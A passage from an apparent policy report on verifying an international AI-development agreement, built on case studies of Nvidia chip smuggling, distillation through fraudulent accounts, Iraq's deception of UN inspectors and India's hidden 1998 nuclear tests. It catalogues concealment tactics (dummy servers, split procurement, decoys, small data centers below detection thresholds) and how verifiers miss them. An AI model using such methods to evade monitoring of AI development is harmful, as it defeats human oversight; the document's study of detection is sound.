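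In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer. The day before the visit, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection Sun introduced himself as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

A dummy server copies only the features an observer is expected to check. The dummies had boxes and serial numbers, so counting boxes and reading serial numbers could not expose them, but switching them on would have. Even if half of the 2,107 units had been genuine, a random sample of ten would have had a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of including at least one dummy. This check works only if the inspector is in the building and chooses the machines.

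The order forms, leases, warehouses and audit results were consistent with one another because, according to prosecutors, one group had arranged them all. But the group could not arrange data centers big enough to use the servers. The volume of orders made the compliance team suspicious, and it was also why the defendants needed false leases.

As in the Florida case, prosecutors did not say what first led them to investigate. Much of their evidence comes from the group's efforts to hide what it was doing. Surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded Sun with the hair dryer, and the indictment includes messages the group sent over encrypted apps. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations* (2026) treats the case as a failure of companies to police themselves. That criticism is fair to Supermicro as a whole but a little hard on its compliance staff, who did notice a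 problem. If the charges are true, a board member with sales to make overrode them.

Concealment on this scale cost little compared with the money involved. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the markup paid by the eventual users in China covered the cost of the warehouses and the shuttle bus. The method was not new either. Gerut notes that in 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid the Justice Department a $150,000 fine.

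### Charges, pleas and Megaspeed

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the New York indictment. It adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The people and companies now in the case are listed below.

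| Person or company | Part in the case | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Broker | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing set for September 2027 |
| Liaw | Supermicro co-founder | Pleaded not guilty; due in court in May 2027 |
| Chang | Supermicro manager in Taiwan | Charged; has not appeared in court |
| Shao | Chinese electronics executive | Charged on December 8 |
| Supermicro | Maker of the servers | Not a defendant; says that its staff deceived it |
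| Megaspeed | Alleged beneficiary | Named in the charges; not a defendant |

Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty under a deal that requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. Supermicro says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

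The allegation against Megaspeed is newer and less detailed. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the charge as a conspiracy between an executive working for Megaspeed and other businessmen. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), calls the charge the Trump administration's most definitive statement so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle chips. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be separate companies with different suppliers.

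Suspicion of Megaspeed began with a gap between the number of Nvidia chips it had imported and the number found at its sites. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 chips, but when Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. If Megaspeed was smuggling chips, it had far better cover than Janford or Company-1, because visitors to its data centers would see tens of thousands of working chips and could learn that some were missing only by comparing what they saw with the import records.

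### Nvidia's position

Nvidia is not a defendant in either case. When prosecutors announced the first New York charges, a spokesperson said strict compliance with export law was a priority and Nvidia was working with customers and the government on it (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). By July, Nvidia was reportedly tightening its checks on servers further (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

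In August, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people over a separate batch of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers entered China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two employees of the server maker Supermicro, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

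Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) adds that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Huang had a personal reason to face questions because he had had an affair with the businesswoman who formerly led Megaspeed. The new indictment came five days after the hearing.

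Nvidia may well have followed the rules and still sold chips that ended up in China. It sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to cloud companies and distributors, and each resale makes it harder for Nvidia to recognize a false customer.

### How many chips got through

Two research groups have estimated the size of the whole smuggling trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown quantity and calculates the total, to show how the totals are spread. The unknowns included the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The model covered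 two routes, the first through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and the second through real cloud companies that buy in bulk and pass on part of what they buy. Janford fits the first route, and prosecutors would now put Megaspeed in the second.

As a check, the CNAS team searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers mentioned implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. The team considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips that do not exist or that other sellers also advertise.

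Epoch AI first added up the public allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. H100-equivalents measure computing power, so this total cannot be compared directly with CNAS's count of chips. Epoch AI estimates, for instance, that the servers in the Supermicro case held about 80,000 chips with the power of 141,000 H100s. Megaspeed's missing chips add another 111,000 H100-equivalents, so almost nine-tenths of the total comes from two cases, neither of which has come to trial.

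The group then estimated how much smuggling nobody had reported. In simplified form, the calculation is

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of an alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China, and journalists and prosecutors detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled would be about 560,000. The total would be 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and about 180,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI considered rates across that range and settled on a middle value of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends more on the detection rate, which is hard to know for any hidden activity, than on all the other inputs.

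A second calculation multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell in a year. It gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first. Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated 660,000 through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The agreement between the two calculations is somewhat reassuring, though both depend on press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

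Both figures, 140,000 and 300,000, could be too low. CNAS's figure is the median of its estimates for a single year, so its model gives even odds that the true number was higher. Epoch AI's sum counts only shipments that journalists or prosecutors had made public. That sum could also be too high, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. New cases also keep appearing. In the autumn of 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

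For a verifier, the width of these ranges is more informative than their midpoints. Export controls have applied for years to a physical product that only a few companies make, but skilled analysts are still uncertain by a factor of five about how much has leaked.

### Borrowed accounts and disguised employers

Intermediaries can supply an agent developer with access to stronger AI models as well as chips. A stronger model is the cheapest source of supervised examples. Copying a model's skills from its answers is called distillation, and American AI companies forbid competitors to do it with their products. They also restrict access from China, so Chinese users go through resellers and proxy services.

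The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, collected the evidence in a 2026 report. Anthropic reported campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. OpenAI reported that DeepSeek had masked its requests by sending them through third parties. The committee also found a wholesaler that supplied more than 70 smaller resellers, and a service with over 20,000 customers that appeared to use accounts tied to American universities. To an AI company, such an account would appear to belong to a university, much as Supermicro's auditors saw what appeared to be a cloud company.

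These are accusations by competitors, and the committee was arguing for tougher laws. Still, Anthropic could count the accounts and attribute them to particular companies, which suggests that this kind of front is easier to expose than a warehouse in Southeast Asia. The seller of an AI service handles every request itself and can compare thousands of accounts, while a chip maker learns nothing more about a chip after shipping it unless the chip can send back data.

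Front companies can also order custom chips. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered nearly three million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, presenting them as its own products, and diverted them to Huawei, which was under a strict US export ban. The order looked ordinary, but in October 2024 researchers exposed the diversion by finding one of the components inside a Huawei AI processor.

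Front companies can also hire engineers. In March 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau accused SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of using a company in Samoa as cover to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary and recruit local engineers. The bureau has investigated more than 100 Chinese companies over illegal recruitment since the end of 2020. A covert AI agent project might hire through a games studio or a consultancy. The disguise could fool the labor ministry for a long time, but the engineers would probably know what they were building and could report it.

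Employees sometimes hide their work for another company. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while also serving, without Google's knowledge, as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up.

### Checking after the first sale

These networks exploited a system in which the first sale gets the most scrutiny. That scrutiny can reveal little, as a case in Texas shows. The Wire China reports that a buyer named Hsu agreed to purchase more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo described the deal as a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. Selling to an American company requires no export license, so Lenovo had only the buyer's word for what would happen to the chips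 next.

Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need licenses either when most of these chips moved. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a license to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. This would make Company-1's purchases harder, though a front company with an address in Tampa might still try to claim the exception.

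CNAS proposed tracking the chips instead. Owners would notify the Commerce Department of every export, re-export and change of ownership, so that each chip had a named holder. Chip designers would also add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. For example, a trusted server could send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key stored inside it and send back. The server would measure the round-trip time. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out China. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

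Such a check would have exposed the fake servers in the August 2025 audit, because a plastic and metal copy has no key to sign with. The auditors would have had the serial number of every server that failed to respond. A monthly check could have come too late to stop the first shipments, since prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks. But Company-1 bought servers for two years, and the scheme would have ended after the first large batch if the seller had refused new orders from any customer whose chips failed to respond. The smugglers would then have needed a new front company for each batch, a form of split procurement that takes more people and paperwork and carries more risk.

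Tracking would be much less effective against a small project. Chips can stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as repairs and power cuts. If 1 percent of a cloud company's 10,000 chips were out of service at any time, that would be 100 chips, more than Surge AI needed. Chips sold before the requirement took effect would also go untracked unless their owners agreed to install the software, and a worldwide register would have to start with many chips whose owners are unknown.

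People involved in a scheme can also reveal what happened after a sale. The August audit needed about 100 helpers to unpack servers that did not work, and any of them could have become suspicious. CNAS recommended paying whistleblowers who report export violations, through a program modeled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also recommended more funding for the enforcement agency. It estimated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double the agency's yearly budget for enforcing export controls.

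Even perfect tracking would show a verifier only where a chip is and who owns it. According to the House committee, Chinese companies can lawfully use advanced American chips in other countries through cloud services, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia this way. Those chips would all pass a location check. Under a rule against agents, a front company could rent 64 chips from an honest provider for a few weeks without moving any hardware. Only the provider could notice, and only if it were required to ask who the customer was, who was paying, and what the chips were training.

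## Split purchasing and deceived inspectors in Iraq, 1985–1998

A provider that questions its customers can still miss a covert project that buys only a little from each of many providers. This tactic, called split procurement, divides a revealing purchase among several buyers, sellers or dates so that no single order looks unusual. Iraq relied on it in the 1980s while secretly trying to build nuclear weapons, and kept a biological weapons program even more secret. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq tried to hide both programs from United Nations inspectors who had the right to go anywhere in the country.

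Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected its declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, officials in Baghdad debated whether to leave the treaty. David Kay, an American who later led nuclear inspections in Iraq, said in a talk, *Iraqi Inspections* (Kay, 1993), that Saddam Hussein asked the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar whether staying in would hinder the secret program. Jaffar said, correctly, that it would not. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited three places within 100 meters of one another at the Tuwaitha research center. The center had 80 more buildings, and the inspectors never asked to enter any of them. The program eventually employed about 20,000 people.

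### Dividing the orders

Jaffar chose to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate out the form of uranium needed for a bomb. The United States had abandoned the method decades earlier, and much of the technology was unclassified. The main parts were not on nuclear export control lists, but Iraq needed them in quantities that were hard to obtain. Its first production plant, at Tarmiya, needed about 10,000 tonnes of soft iron for the magnets and almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, which very few companies made.

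*EMIS Procurement*, from *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2003), describes how Iraq bought large pieces of iron from a foundry in western Europe. An Iraqi state electrical company ordered six pieces. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces from the same foundry. Six of those had the same specifications as the Iraqi pieces, and twelve more were halves of that shape. Anyone at the foundry who had compared the two orders could have connected them.

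Iraq bought about 40 power supplies from seven manufacturers in four countries, and its engineers copied several of the designs. One American manufacturer sold Iraq six units, with training and spare parts, for about $1 million. An official letter stated that the six were for heating equipment and electrical testing, uses that fitted their general specifications. But five of them also had the voltage stability that calutrons require.

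Iraq also divided designs among suppliers. It was developing gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, and needed parts for 50 prototypes. *Preventing Illegal Exports* records that Iraq gave drawings of individual components to four companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. It had ordered machine tools from some of them, and asked for the components as samples to check what a machine could produce.

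The builders at Tarmiya knew little more than the suppliers. A Yugoslav state company built the plant, believing it would house workshops for heavy military equipment. Once the company handed over a group of buildings, its staff could not go back into them. They noticed that their Iraqi supervisor kept having to consult someone else, and concluded that an unknown firm, probably from western Europe, was supplying the technology.

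Sometimes Iraq didn't need to split its orders. It received about 800 tonnes of specialized copper conductor from a single Finnish company. Iraqi officials worried that the order would give them away, but the company apparently never asked what the copper was for. Iraq doesn't seem to have paid much extra for secrecy. Jaffar once showed Kay an invoice for maraging steel, a strictly controlled alloy used in centrifuges, and the price was only a few cents a pound above the world market. Delays were a bigger problem. Iraq's new foundry, built in 1988, could not make suitable iron for the magnets until June 1990.

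Split purchasing fails to hide a program if someone looks at all the orders together. Kay thought the most important benefit of export controls was shared information, because it lets officials see a pattern that no single seller could. Governments did not share this information about Iraq, sometimes even between their own departments. The US Commerce Department licensed one shipment without consulting the Defense Department because it expected Defense to object.

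### Moving the evidence

The Security Council's ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and its long-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran the rest. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no banned nuclear material. Eight days later, according to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq admitted only to what the IAEA had known about before the war.

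The first nuclear inspection found little. As the inspectors were leaving, an American analyst looking at satellite photographs saw Iraqis digging up large objects they had buried beside Tuwaitha before the team arrived. He recognized the odd shapes from another site that had been bombed in the war.

Kay helped to lead a second team in June 1991, a trip he recalled in an oral history, Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). Washington would not let the team show the photographs to the Iraqis, and the IAEA's rules gave Iraq at least a day's notice of each visit. Iraqi officials first drove the inspectors to the wrong place, as a satellite navigation receiver showed. The officials then barred them from a military camp, where the inspectors could hear crews moving equipment.

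With only five or six people left on his team, Kay told the Iraqis one evening that he would be going "toward" a base they already knew about. The next morning his driver overtook the escort, later made a U-turn across the highway, and reached the gate of a different base before the escort could warn anyone. The base commander refused to let the team in but allowed three inspectors to climb a water tower. Ninety seconds into their video, dust rose behind the base as trucks left by a back exit that the satellite analysts had missed. Other inspectors drove around the base and photographed a convoy of more than 85 vehicles carrying calutron parts, while Iraqi guards fired. Kay believes the commander let them climb the tower because the security services had never told him what they had put on his base.

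This account is Kay's own, given nine years later, but the photographs ended the argument over whether Iraq had been enriching uranium. Inspectors could take them because the magnets were so large that moving them required tank transporters. An AI company could copy a model to another country and delete the original before inspectors entered the building. To show that something was missing, a verifier would need records fixed in advance, such as hashes of each stage of training.

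### An animal-feed factory in the desert

Iraq began its biological weapons work in earnest in 1985, at its main chemical weapons complex. Foreign companies had designed and built much of that complex, and their involvement had exposed its purpose. Iraq avoided this mistake at Al Hakam, a plant for producing biological agents that it built between March and December 1988 in the desert 60 kilometers from Baghdad. According to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, no foreign contractor worked there, and other Iraqi agencies ordered the equipment. Foreign governments refused export licenses for large fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow, so Iraq took fermenters from a veterinary laboratory. Western intelligence agencies did not identify the plant, and nobody bombed it during the 1991 Gulf War.

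Before biological inspectors arrived in 1991, Iraqi staff cleaned the sites, removed documents, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories. The cover story for the Al Hakam plant was that it would produce single-cell protein, an animal feed made of microbes. In September 1991 inspectors noticed air-defense units around the perimeter, bunker-style buildings set far apart, and a weak economic case for the product. But their samples tested negative, and they assumed that nobody could produce dangerous germs there because the plant had so little equipment to contain them. In 1994 an internal inspection report still concluded that Al Hakam could not be used for biological weapons, which infuriated some inspectors on the team, according to a chronology by CBW Events.

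Kay saw the same mistake at Iraq's main site for designing nuclear weapons. An inspector from an American weapons laboratory told him it couldn't be a weapons site, because nobody could work with radioactive material there while meeting current US workplace safety standards. Inspectors of AI companies could make a similar error if they expected a covert project to run its experiments as carefully as a leading laboratory would.

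The better clues at Al Hakam were the ways it differed from a real feed factory. Iraq claimed that it was to be one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, but could not produce any public announcement of it. Iraq had bought a fermenter for the plant with a certificate stating that the machine would go to a different site. It had fitted costly air filters to a building that supposedly housed ordinary animals, and when inspectors asked for another building's ventilation plan, that page was missing.

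### The missing growth medium

Laboratories grow bacteria on a nutrient mixture called growth medium. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. Iraq had imported its supply, and inspectors found packages that still had their original labels. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) recounts that inspectors used the packaging to identify a foreign supplier, who told them the exact types and quantities Iraq had bought. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM drew up a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it still has and what it can show it used. Britain's Iraq Inquiry reports that this comparison strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant.

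UNSCOM published the figures in April 1995, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). In 1988 alone, an Iraqi purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium, ostensibly for the Ministry of Health. By Iraq's own account, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The shipment would have lasted them 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage:

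39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes in storage = 17 tonnes unaccounted for.

At the stated maximum of 200 kilograms a year, hospitals would have used only 1.4 of the 17 tonnes from 1988 through 1994, leaving 15.6 tonnes unexplained. Iraq's figures for its hospitals were imprecise and kept changing, but hospitals would have needed about 2.4 tonnes a year, twelve times that maximum, to use all 17 tonnes in those seven years.

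The packaging was also wrong for hospitals. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so diagnostic laboratories buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, but these shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The shipments included types suited to growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, but not the types hospitals use most.

Iraq replied that the purchase had been a one-time mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had resupplied the damaged hospitals from the tonnes still in storage. Inspectors also learned of more purchases in 1989 and 1990. Iraq produced documents showing deliveries to the health ministry, then admitted that officials had "recreated" the documents.

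The calculation showed that the hospital story was false, so Iraq had to account for 17 tonnes of bacterial growth medium some other way. The calculation could not show which bacteria Iraq had grown or whether it had put them into weapons.

### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

Iraq made its first admission about its biological program five weeks before Hussein Kamel fled the country. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs, and people often credit him with exposing this one. In March 1995 Iraq was still claiming that ten people had done a little defensive research. On July 1, with inspectors pressing it over the growth medium, it admitted orally that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, though it denied ever putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in the written declaration it submitted on August 4.

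UNSCOM gave the dates in the next United Nations report in the series, from October 1995. Its experts strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and medium use to hide the missing tonnes. A country can falsify a material balance this way if inspectors have no independent measure of consumption.

Kamel left Baghdad on August 7 and received asylum in Jordan, so Iraq could no longer know what the inspectors would learn. On August 17 it withdrew its two-week-old declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, officials directed UNSCOM's chairman to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house, his team found boxes holding more than half a million pages, mostly on the nuclear program. Iraq blamed Kamel, claiming that he had hidden everything without the leadership's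 knowledge. It had claimed to have destroyed all such records, but now conceded that in 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the weapons sites to pack up their important documents for the security services.

The supplier's records therefore showed that the cover story was false, and the defection led to the disclosure of most of the rest. Tips from intelligence agencies revealed much less. UNMOVIC found that none of the undeclared sites that governments had reported to the inspectors had any part in the biological program.

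The documents and new admissions also showed that Iraq had destroyed 83 missiles in 1991, not the 89 it had declared. Overstating the number by six helped to conceal undeclared tests and Iraq's efforts to build its own missiles. Counting imports could not give a reliable total once Iraq was making its own engines.

### Evasion without weapons

As far as UNMOVIC could later establish, Iraq had destroyed its biological agents in 1991, but it had done so secretly, on an oral order that nobody could date, and it could not prove the quantities. The United Nations (1999) reported that UNSCOM had no firm figures for either side of a biological balance. Iraq also kept obstructing inspectors until they left in December 1998, and afterward it imported missile parts illegally. Many officials and analysts took this conduct as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction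 Programs* (2002), a CIA assessment, stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. Kay, too, told the US Senate in *Iraq Beyond the Crisis Du Jour* (2002) that Iraq had misled inspectors about "continuing activities" in the nuclear field. After the 2003 invasion, he led the search for the weapons and concluded that large stockpiles were unlikely to turn up, as the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports. An unexplained gap in the records does not show that the missing material still exists. Evasion is equally weak evidence if a government without weapons would also have reason to evade. James Sutterlin, Kay's interviewer, had suggested at a U.S. Institute of Peace event that Saddam Hussein's standing in the region would suffer if he publicly admitted to having no weapons.

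### Whether AI has a growth medium

Chips resemble Iraq's fermenters more than its growth medium, because both can be used for many kinds of lawful and unlawful work. A fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and UNSCOM had to monitor 79 sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, because so many lawful businesses owned suitable equipment. Lawful demand for chips also has no clear limit like the hospitals' 200 kilograms of growth medium, because a cloud company can find lawful work for almost any number of chips.

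A material balance for chips can still reveal that some are missing, as it did at Megaspeed. But like location tracking, it cannot show what the remaining chips are used for.

Simulated office tasks are a closer parallel to Iraq's growth medium. A company that has declared that it is building a coding assistant would struggle to explain an order for tens of thousands of these tasks, and the data company that sold them would have invoices and probably copies of the tasks.

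The comparison is imperfect because UNSCOM knew roughly how much medium hospitals needed, but nobody has established how many office tasks a genuine coding project needs, and some developers do train coding models on general tasks. The verifier would have to collect figures from many developers before it could call any order excessive. A developer can also buy a task once and use it thousands of times, whereas bacteria consume their medium.

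A developer might also stop buying tasks and make its own, as Alibaba's team did for coding. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the invasion, found that in the 1990s Iraqi scientists had similarly researched how to make growth medium domestically. The group found no direct evidence that they grew anthrax on it. For AI, counting the hours that paid specialists spend writing and checking office tasks may work better than counting the tasks, at least while developers still need those specialists.

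UNSCOM could also demand explanations because Iraq had lost a war, and few verifiers will have that power. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that future inspectors are unlikely to receive the same right to go anywhere at any time. A national regulator could probably obtain a data company's invoices under its own country's law, but a rival state would have to persuade foreign suppliers to hand them over. Even UNSCOM, with the Security Council's backing, found that some governments would not say what their companies had sold to Iraq.

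## Hiding a site from satellites, from India's 1998 nuclear tests to undeclared data centers

A rival state that cannot send inspectors or read suppliers' invoices can still photograph a country from orbit without its permission. In Iraq, satellites gave inspectors their first good lead. They are much less useful against a government that knows what the analysts look for. In May 1998, India surprised the United States by testing nuclear weapons at a site that American satellites had watched for years.

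### Night work at Pokhran

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. In late 1995 American analysts saw from satellite images that it was preparing another test at Pokhran, a range in the Rajasthan desert. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) recounts that the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop. When Indian officials asked why he thought they were planning a test, he showed them the images of vehicles and test equipment being moved. India suspended the work, but its officials had learned which movements revealed test preparations.

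The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that wanted India to have nuclear weapons, took office in late March 1998. The tests followed on May 11. Crews at Pokhran worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its old parking spots by dawn, so that daytime pictures would show an unchanged range. They hid signs of the shafts under camouflage netting, and the sensor cables under sand and local plants. They called one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal" in case anyone was listening to the range's communications. Scientists left home in small groups, supposedly for conferences, traveled to other places under false names, and then went on to Pokhran, where they wore army fatigues so that from above they looked like the soldiers who maintained the range.

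Very few people knew that India had decided to test, and even senior cabinet ministers were unaware of it. According to *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for the US Congress, when American officials raised the subject that spring, Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing their security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. Some of those who gave these assurances may have believed them.

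India also prepared a decoy more than 1,000 miles away at Chandipur, its missile range on the east coast. Staff there were getting ready to test the Trishul, a short-range air-defense missile of little interest to American intelligence. They brought in extra equipment to make this look like a test of the Agni, a much larger ballistic missile. Clark thinks the decoy worked, and cites press reports that American satellites were watching Chandipur, with little or no coverage of Pokhran. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA's director, told reporters he wouldn't give the story much credence.

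### Why American analysts missed it

Jeremiah had ten days for the review. His report is secret, but he presented the main findings at a press conference on June 2, 1998. He said American officials had assumed that Indian politicians would behave like Western ones, who often drop campaign promises once in office. The officials also could not see why India would give up economic benefits to conduct a test. The BJP's manifesto had promised to "induct" nuclear weapons, meaning to bring them into service. The South Asia specialist C. Christine Fair has argued that, given this promise, the tests should have been at most a tactical surprise, not a strategic one.

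The intelligence agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. Satellites took far more pictures than people had time to examine, and Jeremiah said that "an awful lot of stuff" went unexamined. He recommended bringing in outside experts to argue against the prevailing view, and having the agencies coordinate their satellites, listening stations and human sources to investigate the same question.

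Even with more analysts, the United States might have missed the preparations for the tests. Jeremiah's team had ten analysts review the old material for about five days. Knowing that the tests had happened, they could piece together signs that something was under way. But similar activity had gone on at Pokhran throughout the 1990s, so analysts in May would have had to recognize that the last few days before the tests were unusual. Jeremiah attributed the failure roughly equally to American shortcomings and Indian secrecy.

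Showing India the satellite images in 1995 had helped it hide its preparations for the 1998 tests. Jeremiah still defended the decision, because the protest had probably prevented a test and intelligence has no value unless someone uses it. Verifiers of an AI agreement would face the same choice whenever they found a site, because explaining how they found it could help others hide. They would also start from a worse position, because researchers have already published most of the methods for finding data centers.

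In other ways, a data center is harder to hide than the work at Pokhran. India had to conceal its preparations for about seven weeks, and much of the equipment could be back in place by morning. A data center gives off heat day and night for as long as it runs. But American analysts knew exactly where India would test, whereas an undeclared data center could be anywhere. India's secrecy also ended when seismic stations around the world detected the explosions, and nothing comparable happens when a developer finishes training a model.

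### What 10 megawatts looks like

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network add to that, and published estimates of the total run from about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the low end:

10,000 H100-equivalents × 1 kilowatt = 10 megawatts (MW).

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 MW. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. Almost all this electricity turns into heat, and much of the cooling equipment is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

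The table shows how a site's appearance changes with its size. The last column gives the time the chips would need, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days |
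| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so they usually serve very big buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small strongly suggests a data center. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same chillers as supermarkets and mid-size offices, so its cooling equipment doesn't stand out. One with 100 fits entirely inside a 12-meter shipping container.

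Electricity use becomes less distinctive in the same way. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data center's use barely changes. But a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine could also draw a steady 10 MW, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, which average 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A verifier also needs the utility's cooperation to see its records, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them.

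Generators also leave traces. Epoch AI uses land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and images of cooling equipment to look for data centers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. xAI, for example, began powering its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. But permit searches work best in countries that publish their permits, and a government running a covert project could exempt itself from needing them.

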